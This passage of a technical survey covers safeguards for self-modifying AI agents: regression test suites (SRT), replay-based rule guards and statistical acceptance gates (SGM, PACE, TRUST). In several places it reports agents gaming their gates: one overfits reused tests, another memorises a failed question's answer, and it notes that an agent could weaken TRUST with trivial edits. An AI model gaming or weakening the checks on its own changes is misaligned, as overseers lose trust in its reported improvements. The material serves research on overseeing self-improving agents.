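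SRT builds its checks from the agent's own past runs. For each skill, it keeps up to 64 runs, both successes and failures, with the input, every tool call, the final answer and the verdict on that answer. A language model reads these runs and writes eight checks. Each check has a reworded task input, one of three kinds of condition that the run must meet, and a label of "critical" or "warning".

| Kind of check | What it requires | Example for a skill that looks up passages |
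|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The answer agrees with one already verified | The answer lists the same suppliers, in any order |
| Trace | A certain step occurs during the run | The skill removes duplicate passages before ranking them |
| Negative | A pattern from a failed run does not recur | No answer appears without a supporting passage |

If a program can't determine whether two answers mean the same thing, five votes from language models decide. Yi and colleagues found that removing the negative checks increased the loss on old tasks from 7.3 to 11.4 percentage points, more than removing any other part of the system did.

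Rewording the inputs makes it harder for a skill to pass by fitting the stored examples. In a trial with 300 updates, a gate that compared outputs with exact snapshots led to a pass rate of 97.2% on the inputs it used, but only 71.0% on reworded inputs it had never used. With SRT, the rates were 96.1% and 90.3%.

The choice of model for writing the checks also made a difference. Yi and colleagues tried five models both as the agent and as the writer of its checks. Each agent's own model was the worst at writing its checks. The researchers suspect that a model that overlooks something when using a skill is likely to overlook it again when writing the test.

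### The decision rule, worked with eight checks

SRT's controller, the part that makes the decision, runs all eight checks on a candidate. If none fails, the candidate becomes the next version. If more than half of the checks fail critically, the controller rejects the candidate at once. It sends all other candidates to repair.

| Failures among the eight checks | Critical failures ÷ 8 | Decision |
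|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Commit |
| One warning | 0 | Repair |
| Four critical, two warnings | 0.5 | Repair |
| Five critical | 0.625 | Reject |

The controller divides by all eight checks, whatever their labels, so a suite with only four critical checks can never cause an immediate rejection.

For a repair, the controller sends the failing input, the expected behaviour and the candidate's actual behaviour to the program that proposed the edit. The program revises the edit, and the controller reruns the same eight checks and applies the same rule. It allows up to three repairs, then rejects the candidate and keeps the incumbent if any warning still fails. Like the loop in *LLM-as-Code*, SRT commits no version with a failing check. The labels only determine which candidates get a chance at repair.

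Yi and colleagues illustrate the rule with a made-up case. A skill finds passages, removes duplicates with an inherited helper function, and ranks the rest. A useful edit replaces the ranking method, which counted matching words, with a neural network that reads the question and passage together, but it also drops the helper without mentioning it. The outcome checks pass because the final answers are the same as before on inputs without duplicates. A trace check that requires the skill to remove duplicates before ranking fails on an input full of repeated passages. The controller reports the failure, and the first repair restores the helper and keeps the new ranking method. The unchanged suite then passes, and the controller commits the edit.

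Repair mainly helps by keeping improvements that the gate would otherwise reject. On one benchmark, SRT rejected 28.8% of proposals without repair and 14.1% with it. Removing repair also lowered accuracy on new tasks by 3.2 points but hardly changed the loss on old tasks.

Repaired versions are a little less reliable. Skills that passed at the first attempt met 91.0% of the checks on inputs that SRT had never used, compared with 85.4% for skills that needed all three repairs. A repair that starts from one failing input can fix that input and little else. This may explain why the rejection threshold matters even though every committed version passes every check. When Yi and colleagues raised the threshold for immediate rejection to six critical failures, the loss on old tasks rose from 7.3 to 9.1 points, probably because more of the badly damaged candidates were repaired and then passed.

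Edits make up 71% of the proposals, and the rule needs some adjustment for the rest. If a proposal merges two skills, the merged skill must pass both suites. If it deletes a skill, the remaining library must still pass the deleted skill's checks. New skills, which make up 18% of proposals, have no history to test, so SRT admits them directly and writes their checks later.

### How much the gate preserved

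Yi and colleagues ran SRT on Lifelong AgentBench, a benchmark for agents that keep learning, and on two question-answering benchmarks, SealQA and OfficeQA Pro. Old tasks supplied the initial skills, and a stream of new tasks then drove 600 or 1,000 rounds of changes. A separate set of old tasks measured what the agent had kept. Four existing programs proposed the changes, and each ran with and without SRT on the same stream of proposals.

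In all twelve combinations, SRT raised accuracy on the old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points. Accuracy on the new tasks fell by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Running and judging the checks increased the running time by 11% to 16%.

The gap was largest on Lifelong AgentBench with a proposal program called SkillRL. The table compares SRT in that setting with other ways of limiting capability erosion, the decline in an agent's performance on earlier tasks as it keeps changing itself.

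| Method | Erosion, in points | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.7 | 62.4% |
| Rehearsing stored old tasks | 13.1 | 58.5% |
| Weak limit on how much a skill may change | 11.2 | 56.6% |
| Strong limit on how much a skill may change | 7.9 | 49.1% |
| SRT | 7.3 | 60.9% |

The strong limit keeps erosion almost as low as SRT, but it lowers performance on new tasks by 13 points. It slows every edit, including the good ones, while SRT stops only edits that break a check. Across six of the twelve combinations, SRT committed 75.3% of proposals at the first attempt and eventually rejected 12.0%, so it preserved old abilities while still accepting most changes.

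Erosion of 7.3 points is still a loss, and it happened even though every change to an existing skill had passed that skill's tests. The damage therefore came from behaviour the tests missed or from new skills that had no tests yet.

### Stored tests against fresh ones

An agent could write new tests for every change instead of storing old ones. Yi and colleagues compared the two kinds of gate using the same proposals and repair procedure for both.

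| Tests | Erosion, in points | Accuracy on new tasks | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight stored tests | 7.3 | 60.9% | 14.0% |
| Four fresh tests for each change | 8.9 | 60.4% | 14.0% |
| Eight fresh tests for each change | 7.1 | 60.8% | 23.1% |

On the same budget, stored tests reduced erosion by 1.6 points compared with fresh tests. Yi and colleagues attribute this to persistence, but the budget allowed only four fresh tests per change. With eight, fresh tests protected the old tasks just as well. Storing tests helps mainly because the agent writes each one only once and can therefore use more of them within the same budget.

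The danger in repair is that the tests may change between attempts. Yi and colleagues counted how many repaired and accepted versions did worse on old tasks. The share was 9% when the suite was frozen during repair, 13% when the gate wrote new tests from the skill's history at each attempt, and 24% when the new tests took the candidate into account. A candidate that fails one suite may pass an easier one by luck, and tests written with the candidate in view can copy its mistakes. An agent that repairs its own code should therefore keep the tests fixed until it has accepted or rejected the change.

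### Refreshing the suite and removing wrong checks

A suite can stay fixed during one decision but change between decisions. SRT rewrites each skill's eight checks every 50 rounds from its recent history. Yi and colleagues compared this schedule with four others. Coverage here is the share of old tasks that resemble the input of at least one check.

| Schedule | Coverage | Erosion, in points | Added running time |
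|---|---|---|---|
| Never change the suite | 0.71 | 10.6 | 11.2% |
| Only add checks | 0.81 | 8.5 | 12.6% |
| Refresh every 10 rounds | 0.83 | 8.0 | 12.9% |
| Refresh every 50 rounds | 0.86 | 7.3 | 14.0% |
| Refresh after every update | 0.89 | 6.9 | 23.5% |

A suite that never changes protects less and less of what the agent does as the agent's work moves away from the tasks behind the original checks. Refreshing the suite after every update gives the best protection, but it takes much more time for a gain of 0.4 points. The result for refreshing every ten rounds looks out of place, because it gave less coverage and took less time than the default despite refreshing five times as often.

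Unlike an ordinary regression suite, which grows with the agent, SRT's suite keeps eight checks for each skill, and a refresh can replace an old check with one for more recent work. By the end of the runs, 22% of the groups of behaviour that the first suites protected had no check left. Carrying the critical checks over at each refresh reduced this to 9% and added only 0.6 points of running time, which seems worthwhile for an agent that needs to keep its old abilities.

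A refresh also accepts a new check only if the current version of the skill passes it. This keeps the suite from blocking every future edit. But if an earlier edit broke something and the gate did not detect it, SRT discards any check that would reveal the damage, because the current version fails that check.

A check that records a bug as correct will block the fix. SRT therefore retires an outcome check when a candidate contradicts it but gives the known correct answer to the task. Yi and colleagues took 60 skills, recorded faulty outputs as verified, and then proposed the correct fix for each. Without retirement, the gate blocked 31% of the fixes, and the repair step changed 9% back into the bug. With retirement, those rates fell to 8% and 2%, while the share of harmful edits that passed the gate rose only slightly, from 11% to 12%.

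Retiring a test works only when the correct answer is known from another source, such as a benchmark. An agent that edits its own shell tool usually has no such answer for the behaviour it is changing, so it would have to rely on its written statement of what the edit was for.

### What eight checks miss

Yi and colleagues also measured the gate's errors directly, on 300 harmful and 300 harmless or useful edits not used to write the checks. SRT let through 11% of the harmful edits and blocked 8% of the others. Its most common miss was an edit that made a skill too narrow. One edit restricted a skill to a single customer, and the gate accepted it because none of the eight checks involved another customer. With twelve checks per skill, the miss rate for such edits fell from 14% to 9%.

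Edits that arose during real runs were harder to judge than these constructed ones. SRT's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of harmful edits caught, was 0.85 on 150 edits from real runs and 0.90 on the constructed edits.

Changes written by people provide a more realistic test. Yi and colleagues replayed 204 changes from a public collection of agent skills, using only checks based on behaviour before each change. The collection's later history showed that 23 of the changes broke something that someone then had to fix. SRT would have rejected 16 changes, including 7 of the harmful ones, and sent another 17 to repair, including 4 of the harmful ones. It would have accepted the other 12 harmful changes, just over half, without repair. A rejection from SRT is therefore a useful warning, but an acceptance is much weaker evidence that a change is safe.

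The checks can also help a person decide. Eighteen graduate students in software engineering judged whether edits preserved the old behaviour. They were right 54.8% of the time when they saw only the changed lines, and 84.6% of the time when they also saw SRT's checks and results. They also needed about a third less time with the checks and results.

### The coverage bound

The suite's coverage puts a limit on how much an accepted edit can damage, if certain assumptions hold. Take all the old tasks that depend on one skill, and score each between 0 and 1. Let $d_t$ be the score that task $t$ loses through the edit. Suppose that passing the suite guarantees no loss on a covered task, so that $d_t\le 0$ there. An uncovered task can lose at most its whole score, so $d_t\le 1$. Averaging over all $n$ tasks gives

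$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_t d_t\;\le\;\frac{\text{number of uncovered tasks}}{n}=1-\text{Cov}.$$

With 100 old tasks, of which 86 are covered, the average loss from one accepted edit is at most 0.14.

The bound depends mostly on the guarantee for covered tasks, which doesn't hold in practice. Yi and colleagues count a task as covered if it is in the same behaviour group as some check's input, but a skill can handle one member of a group and fail on another. The bound also requires that only one skill changes at a time and that the coverage estimate is right. They split the measured erosion by coverage to see how far actual results depart from the bound.

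| | Covered tasks | Uncovered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of old tasks | 86% | 14% |
| Tasks that lose score after an accepted edit | 4.0% | 18% |
| Share of all erosion | 58% | 42% |

If the guarantee held, covered tasks would cause no erosion. They lost score far less often than uncovered tasks, so the checks offer some protection, but there are so many more covered tasks that they still account for most of the erosion. Better coverage would help with the uncovered 14%. Reducing the rest requires stronger checks on behaviour that the suite already touches, much as line coverage needs a mutation score beside it.

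If a check wrongly clears a covered task with probability at most $\epsilon$, the bound on expected loss becomes $1-\text{Cov}+\epsilon\,\text{Cov}$. Yi and colleagues measured an error rate of 2.5% when a program decides the check and 7% when a language model does, which raises the bound from 0.14 to about 0.16 and 0.20 respectively. The bound applies to a single edit, so losses can add up over several. Even at 0.14 per edit, eight accepted edits to the same skill could remove every old ability that depends on it.

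Sampling weakens the protection further. The gate in *ESCROW* (2026) runs only a sample of the stored old cases in each round. It enforces its limit exactly on those cases, but the others are protected only if a later sample happens to include them.

### Joint changes, side effects and changes to the whole harness

SRT tests each skill against its own suite, so it can miss regressions caused by two edits in combination. Yi and colleagues studied 180 cases in which two skills shared a helper function and changed in the same round. With separate suites, both skills kept working in only 71.2% of cases. Adding a test that exercised the shared helper after both edits raised this to 81.6%. The added test caught 71% of the regressions that the separate suites had missed, but a similar test caught only 52% when five connected skills changed at once.

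Side effects that outlast a run are also hard to catch, because SRT starts every check in a clean environment. A shell tool that leaves a command running in the background after it should have stopped would look fine, since the next check starts without the leftover process. SRT missed 34% of the faults that left something behind between calls and 47% of the faults in which an edit caused an irreversible action, such as sending a message too early. Rejecting a candidate can't undo a message it has already sent, so tests of such actions need a simulated recipient.

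It is unclear how well these results carry over to an agent that rewrites its whole harness. A skill has a limited set of uses, and SRT can collect past runs for each one. But an edit to the code that compresses the agent's context affects every task, including seemingly unrelated ones. *HarnessX* (2026) applies a no-regression rule to the whole harness, rejecting any candidate that fails a task earlier runs had solved. On GAIA, a benchmark with many different kinds of task, progress with a single harness stalled because an edit that helps one kind of task can hurt another, and the rule then rejects it.

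### When no gain may offset a loss

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) rule out accepting a change just because it fixes more than it breaks. After a failure, their agent writes new rules for its own behaviour, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". An outside program that the agent cannot edit decides which rules stay.

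To test a rule, the program replays up to three sessions in which the failure that prompted the rule occurred, and up to two sessions with behaviour worth protecting. It scores each session from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as task completion and correct use of tools. The rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, and no score in any replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more. A rule that raises the relevant score by 0.30 in a failed session is therefore still rejected if it lowers a score in a protected session by 0.06.

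The program rejected 383 rules based on replays. Of these, 211 had improved the failing case they were meant to fix but damaged something that used to work. An agent that only checked whether its fix worked would have kept all 211. The number of harmful rules was probably higher, because each test covered at most two protected sessions.

Rules that pass individually can still conflict, so a second check, the regression guard, replays every stored case with all the accepted rules in force. It fails the whole set if any score in any case has dropped by 0.05 or more, however much the other cases have improved.

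*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether this strictness helps. Its system also edits a library of skills, and it tries each edit on 36 past tasks, about half of which the agent had solved before. An edit must bring a net improvement without increasing the number of failures among the previously solved tasks. On tasks with electronic health records, the model gpt-oss-120b solved 40.6% without skills, 88.8% with the full system, and 81.8% when edits only had to bring a net improvement. The seven-point difference between the last two is suggestive at best, because each version had only three runs and results varied by several points between runs.

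Removing the gate altogether did far more harm. When the system tried one edit at a time and kept every one, the agent solved 40.1% of the tasks, no more than it had without skills. Running tests for the same computing time but ignoring the results didn't help much either. The rule in *GRASP* is still looser than the regression guard because it counts failures, so an edit may break one solved task if it restores another.

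Even the stricter guard failed to detect a slow decline. On AppWorld, with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent with self-written rules at first scored 0.017 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the same agent without them. By the last quarter of the tasks, it scored 0.016 lower. Over the same period, its average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and each rule had passed its test before it was added.

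Tayebati and colleagues give several reasons why the guard missed the decline. The guard replays only sessions in which something went wrong, so it has no record of tasks that had always gone well. The decline was also spread over many tasks, and a drop of less than 0.05 in each one raises no alarm. The growing number of rules may also have distracted the model, and replaying an old case may not recreate that situation. SRT also stores successful runs, so it avoids the first problem but would still have trouble with the others.

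Lowering the margin would make the guard more sensitive, but chance failures would also trigger it more often. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), an unchanged agent reran tasks it had solved on every earlier attempt and failed at least once on 25.9% of them. A gate that rejects a candidate for any single loss would therefore often reject one identical to the incumbent.

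## Deciding when test results are noisy

The tests of the shell tool give the same result each time, because the tool runs the same command on the same machine. Results usually vary when a test runs the whole agent on a task, because the model picks each word partly at random, and one different word early in a run can lead to a different command, error message and repair. The outcome can also depend on a slow network or on the grader, as with SRT's votes by five language models. An agent may solve a task in half of its attempts, so one test run is a very small sample of its success rate.

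### How often a higher score is wrong

Many loops use a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent has a 50% chance of solving each test task, and the agent runs both versions once on every task, with all runs independent. The table shows how often the candidate scores higher.

| Candidate's true success rate | With 100 tasks | With 1,000 tasks |
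|---|---|---|
| 45% | 22% | 1% |
| 50% (no real change) | 47% | 49% |
| 55% | 74% | 99% |

A candidate that performs no differently from the incumbent still scores higher almost half the time, regardless of the number of tasks. The rate is below 50% only because some comparisons end in ties. Using more tasks makes the loop less likely to accept an edit that makes the agent worse, but running an agent 1,000 times for every proposed edit is expensive. With 100 tasks, a loop that tries ten edits, each five points worse than the incumbent, accepts at least one more than 90% of the time.

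The gate could require a bigger lead. If the candidate has to solve at least 12 more of the 100 tasks than the current version, an unchanged candidate passes about 5% of the time. But a candidate that is truly five points better passes only about 18% of the time.

Real comparisons are often less noisy than this example. Some tasks are easy for both versions and others are too hard for both, so only the tasks on which the versions differ add noise. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this noise in language models that rewrote their own instructions. Their figures imply a typical error of about 2 to 4 tasks in a comparison on 100 tasks, compared with 7 in this example.

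A little noise can mislead a greedy gate. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe a coding agent that changed its code to stop working on a program once the program would pass the first example in the task. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same, so the gate accepted the edit. If each of the six changed scores had been equally likely to rise or fall, four or more would have risen about a third of the time. But on 300 held-out problems, the average share of test cases passed fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

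Such errors are common. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) ran small Qwen2.5 models that edited their own system prompts, and reused the same 40 tasks to judge the edits. In runs where no large improvement was available, the greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on 120 separate tasks. The smallest model lost 4.9 points over the run, but the largest lost nothing, so the constant rewriting sometimes wasted effort without lowering the score.

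### Reusing the same tests

Running every task many times would average out the randomness of single runs, but the tasks are also a sample. A candidate can outperform the current agent on one set of 100 tasks but not on another. This risk grows when the loop reuses the same tasks every round, because it keeps selecting changes that happen to fit them.

Hu and Tang scored the finished instructions on 600 tasks that the loop had never used. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and a greedy gate kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 reused tasks, the final score on those tasks was 13 to 20 points higher than on the unused ones. With 256 reused tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Choosing the best of four widens the gap because the winner is likely to be lucky as well as good. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the current one.

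An incumbent version that scored well by luck may also block later improvements. If its score on the reused tasks is ten points too high, a candidate whose score isn't inflated must be more than ten points better to replace it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. They found a pattern consistent with it but could not isolate the cause.

The agent can also learn the tests themselves if it sees its failures on them. In a stress test, Gao and colleagues used the same 20 questions to propose changes and to judge them. By the tenth round, the score on those questions had risen by 24.4 points on average. The score on separate questions peaked at 5.1 points above its starting value after one round, then fell to 2.2 points below it.

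In one case, the agent had failed a question about a Lady Gaga remix album, so it stored the question and its correct answer in memory. It then solved that question, and the gate accepted the change. But the agent also retrieved the stored entry for other questions that contained the word "album", and as a result read fewer source passages. On the separate questions, 13 scores fell and none rose.

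Hiding the tests from the part of the agent that writes the edits helps, but results from a very small hidden set are still misleading. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) let a model edit a prompt for six kinds of task over 100 rounds. With ten test tasks of each kind, the measured gain was 6.8 points too high when the model could see the tests and 4.6 points too high when it could not. With 40 of each kind, the error was about one point in both cases.

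### Evidence as winnings from a fair bet

Several gates use an e-value to measure the evidence against the claim that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. An e-value is a number calculated from test results that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is true. If the claim is true, the e-value can reach 100 at most 1% of the time, because otherwise its average would be above 1. A large e-value is therefore good evidence that the candidate is better.

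One way to get an e-value is to bet on the candidate. Start with 1 unit of money, run both versions on the same task, and ignore the task if both pass or both fail. Otherwise, stake half the money on the candidate. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the two versions are equally good, the bet is fair and the average stays at 1. Eight wins in a row turn 1 unit into 25.6. Four wins and two losses, as in the coding agent's case, give

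$$1.5^4\times 0.5^2\approx 1.27,$$

which is hardly any evidence.

The agent can check the total after every task and stop whenever it likes, so statisticians call the test anytime-valid. In a fair game, no rule for when to quit produces a profit on average, so the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An ordinary significance test assumes a number of tasks fixed in advance, and an agent that repeats one after each task and stops at the first good result will accept too many bad candidates.

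*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds an agent around this idea. After each round, the agent records its decision and how much of a fixed allowance for errors it has used. This record, called a certificate, lets a person audit the whole run. The gates differ mainly in what the allowance limits.

### SGM: a limit on any false acceptance

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a statistical test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) limits the chance that the agent accepts even one change during the whole run that makes it worse or has no effect.

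The loop starts with a total error budget $\delta$, say 0.05, and gives the $k$-th test the level

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

The levels are 0.025 for the first test, 0.0083 for the second and 0.00045 for the tenth. Their sum never exceeds 0.05, however long the run continues. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances of each error, so it is also at most 0.05. There is therefore at least a 95% probability that every accepted change is a real improvement, and so that the agent's true score never falls.

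The agent may first screen candidates with quick tests. It then freezes the chosen candidate and the test rules, and reserves the next significance level, before running the current version and the candidate on new tasks. It must also record failed and interrupted tests, or it could restart and regain the error budget it had already used.

The weakness is that later tests become very hard to pass. Wu and colleagues simulated a gain of 0.10, using up to 512 results per test, each either −1 or +1. Their test detected the gain 28.7% of the time at a level of 0.05, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth level. No test could have detected it more than 14.6% of the time at that level. They also prove that if the evidence from any one test has a fixed maximum strength, a loop of this kind accepts only finitely many changes, however long it runs.

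In another experiment, the loop chose settings for a numerical integration program. A gate that used eight randomly drawn results per candidate accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. SGM accepted no such changes and ended with a slightly better program, but it used about nine times as many results. Testing each candidate at a constant level of 0.05 also produced no errors and used slightly fewer results than SGM, so the error budget for the whole run had no measurable benefit here.

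### PACE: each round by itself

PACE uses the half-stake bet described above and accepts a candidate when the money reaches 20. This limits the chance of accepting any given useless candidate to 5%, but PACE does not limit the combined chance of error across rounds. If an agent proposes 30 candidates and none is an improvement, PACE may accept as many as 1.5 of them on average, whereas SGM keeps the chance of accepting even one at 5%.

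ZayxShawn tested PACE by planting a harmful instruction in the agent's prompt, so removing it would bring a large gain. In every run, PACE accepted the removal and no other edits. The greedy gate accepted three or more edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain. PACE also ran 18% fewer tests because it could stop as soon as the evidence was clear. With a milder planted instruction, PACE achieved a gain of 0.14 out of a possible 0.18, while the greedy gate achieved the full 0.18.

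PACE has more trouble detecting small gains because it stakes half its money on every bet. Its total tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. In the 100-task example, a candidate that is truly five points better wins only 55% of those tasks, so PACE will usually reject it, however many tasks it runs.

### TRUST: a limit on the share of bad changes

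TRUST, the gate of Gao and colleagues, allows some errors but limits their share among the accepted changes. It also defines an error differently, as a change that lowers the agent's true score by at least a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Gao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 10 points and the error budget $q$ at 0.30, meaning that on average no more than 30% of the accepted changes may be errors.

Before round $t$ of $T$, let $B_t$ be the remaining budget and $R_{t-1}$ the number of changes accepted so far. The level for the round and the budget left afterwards are

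$$\alpha_t=\min\{\alpha_{\max},\ \rho_t B_t(R_{t-1}+1)\},\qquad B_{t+1}=B_t-\frac{\alpha_t}{R_{t-1}+1}.$$

TRUST accepts the candidate if its e-value reaches $1/\alpha_t$. The fraction $\rho_t$ defaults to $1/(T-t+1)$, an equal share of what remains. A language model may raise or lower $\rho_t$ within the limits $\rho_{\min}$ and $\rho_{\max}$ after reading the proposed change and the history.

With a budget of 0.30 and 30 rounds, the first level is $0.30/30=0.01$, so the evidence must reach 100. Gao and colleagues give no values for $\alpha_{\max}$, $\rho_{\min}$ and $\rho_{\max}$, and the first level is 0.01 only if none of these limits changes it. Because $\rho_{\max}$ is below 1, at least one limit must apply by the last round, when the default would use the whole remaining budget.

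By default each round spends 0.01 of the budget, but the required evidence falls as the agent accepts changes.

| Changes accepted so far | Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 10 |

The test can become easier as the gate accepts more changes, because one bad change is a smaller share of ten accepted changes than of two. If the gate has already accepted $R_{t-1}$ changes, accepting a bad one now adds at most $1/(R_{t-1}+1)$ to the final share of accepted changes that are bad. The chance of accepting a bad change is at most $\alpha_t$, so its expected addition is at most $\alpha_t/(R_{t-1}+1)$, which is the amount TRUST deducts from the budget. These amounts never add up to more than $q$.

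Under this arrangement, a change that does nothing still counts as an acceptance and makes the next test easier to pass. An agent could therefore weaken its own gate by proposing many trivial edits, without breaking the guarantee.

The tolerance also makes ties count as evidence. TRUST has to show only that the candidate is less than 10 points worse, so a tie counts slightly in the candidate's favour. TRUST averages four bets that stake 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the money. With these stakes, 40 ties on unused tasks raise the evidence to about 9. At a tolerance of 15 points, they raise it to about 45, nearly halfway to the first threshold, without the candidate winning any tasks.

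The measured results are just as sensitive to the tolerance. In one setting, Gao and colleagues found that no changes were accepted at a tolerance of zero. At 10 points, 10% of the accepted changes brought no improvement, and at 15 points, 58% brought none.

### TRUST's trial and its price

Gao and colleagues compared the gates on three benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles; DROP, which tests reading and simple arithmetic; and APPS, a set of programming problems. They used two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, on each benchmark, for six settings in total. Each gate ran for 30 rounds with five random seeds and could use up to 40 tasks per round from a pool of 200. They measured the results on 300 separate tasks. The results below are averages over the six settings.

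| Gate | Final gain, in points | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Largest loss during a run, in points | Improving changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 4.96 | 51% |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0 | 1% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 | 8% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 0.05 | 14% |

TRUST nearly eliminated the inferior changes and the losses that came with them, but it also accepted only about 11% to 21% of the improving changes, depending on the setting. On average, it finished only 1.2 points above the greedy gate. The greedy gate finished higher in two of the six settings, by 4.8 points on DROP with DeepSeek and by 1.5 points on APPS with Qwen.

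TRUST missed most improvements but lost little of the possible gain, because a few large repairs brought most of it. Strong evidence for those repairs was easy to get, since the researchers had planted serious flaws in the starting harness. One version included an instruction to answer every question with the title of the first article. When a harness is already good, most of the remaining improvements are small, and TRUST tends to miss those.

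SGM did badly because it had so little data. Its Hoeffding test, which makes few assumptions about the scores, required a lead of about 32 points on 40 tasks in the first round and about 47 in the tenth. SGM accepted three changes across all 30 runs, and a second version with a different test accepted none.

In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang compared several acceptance rules, and none reliably beat the greedy gate over whole runs. In their earlier exploratory runs, agents got worse when no real improvements were available, as ZayxShawn had reported, but this decline did not recur in the preregistered study. The evidence that statistical gates prevent bad changes is much stronger than the evidence that they produce a better final agent. Preventing bad changes matters most if people use every accepted version. If the agent searches offline and releases only its final version, a temporary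 loss of five points may do no harm.

Requiring an edit to win by a simple margin may give much of the protection with less effort. Hamm and Zhang started from an already strong prompt and drew 50 fresh test tasks of each kind in every round. With no margin, 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no gain, and the true average fell by more than two points at some stage in seven of ten runs. When they required a lead of one standard error, the typical size of the random error in the comparison, no run had such a fall, and the final gain dropped only slightly, from 3.7 points to 3.4. A margin of two standard errors reduced the gain to 1.3 points.

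A margin of one standard error is far too small for a formal guarantee. In simulations by Hamm and Zhang, a margin large enough for a guarantee was 19 points with 100 tasks of each kind, and 18,000 runs accepted only one edit in total.

### What each guarantee assumes

SGM assumes that every test uses newly drawn tasks, or that its results can be shown in some other way to be fair to a candidate chosen using earlier results. It also assumes that the scoring method and the mix of tasks stay the same. The agent must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the budget record.

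PACE assumes that a candidate no better than the incumbent has at most a 50% chance of winning each task where the two differ. Reusing tasks can break this assumption, because the agent may have written the candidate to suit them. ZayxShawn relies on the experiments for that case and doesn't claim a proof. Hu and Tang add that picking the best of several candidates before the test also voids the guarantee.

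TRUST allows for reuse with a correction, $\beta$, which the user must set to the most that reuse can raise the average result of an unacceptable candidate. Gao and colleagues set it at 0.01, which on their scale allows for a false advantage of two points. Hu and Tang found scores inflated by 1 to 5 points with 256 reused tasks, so two points may not be enough for a pool of 200. But raising the correction from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the gain on HotpotQA with DeepSeek from 11.6 to 2.8 points. Gao and colleagues offer no way to find the right value from data.

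A gate can also limit how much the agent learns about the tests. Hamm and Zhang keep one set of tasks hidden and tell the agent only whether the gate accepted each candidate. With at most $k$ acceptances in $T$ rounds, the agent can receive at most $(T+1)^k$ different sequences of answers, which limits how closely its candidates can fit the hidden tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same kind of count to certify accepted changes on a reused test set. For 30 rounds and five acceptances, Hamm and Zhang's formula still requires about 5,000 tasks to keep every measured score within five points of the true one with 95% probability.

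This is difficult for an agent that builds its suite from its own work. It needs to see failures to fix them, so it has to keep the tasks it learns from separate from those that decide whether a change is kept. Its tests also reflect the kinds of work it chose and the failures it noticed, so they are not a random sample from a fixed mix of tasks. Sengupta treats it as an open question whether the usual guarantees hold when an agent produces its own data and evaluator. Without random sampling, the gate may still work, but its stated error rate is no longer proved.

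A gate can be too slow to use. Sengupta's design includes an SGM-style gate for changes to the harness, but the live trials on SWE-bench ran without it because it took too long.

### When a suite needs no statistics

An agent can skip these gates if each test gives the same result every time the same code runs and the gate runs all the tests instead of a sample. A failure then shows that the candidate's behaviour differs from what the test requires. The shell-tool tests meet both conditions if their commands don't depend on the network or on a tight time limit.

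The integration experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that a gate can make errors even when test results are deterministic. Every setting had a fixed, stored result on each of 36 problems, yet the gate that sampled eight results per candidate made an error in most runs. The errors came from sampling, and reading all 36 results would have removed them. When the researchers required more accurate solutions, the same gate made no errors in 2,000 runs. SGM reached the same final score with about three times as many results.

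If running every test is too slow, the gate can sometimes stop early without any risk of error. For example, a candidate that is 12 tasks ahead with 10 left is certain to finish ahead, because each remaining task can change the lead by at most one. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) applies this rule to whole batches of candidates. It also describes a faster version that reads the tasks in random order and accepts a small, controlled chance of error. On six recorded loops, the faster version decided every round correctly after reading 19.4% of the scores on average.

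Their certificates cover only one stored table of scores. If the agent behaves randomly, a certificate can correctly show that the candidate won in that table, yet the candidate may lose on the next run. Turning off the model's random choice of words may not make results repeatable, because an output can depend on which other requests the server handles in the same batch.

An agent can check for noise by running its current code, unchanged, through the suite several times. If each of 100 tests fails by chance 1% of the time, the code passes them all in only 37% of runs. A few repetitions will not reveal such a test, since 20 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of more than 10%. If a test gives the same result over many repetitions, the agent can require it to pass. For the other tests, it needs to measure a success rate, allow a margin and do enough runs to distinguish a regression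 from chance.

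## Selecting among many versions of the agent

A gate compares one candidate with one incumbent and discards the loser. If each accepted version replaces the last, the agent has a single line of descent. But version control makes it easy to keep old versions usable, so the agent can also store many versions in an archive and choose any of them as the parent of the next one.

### What a strict no-regression rule forbids

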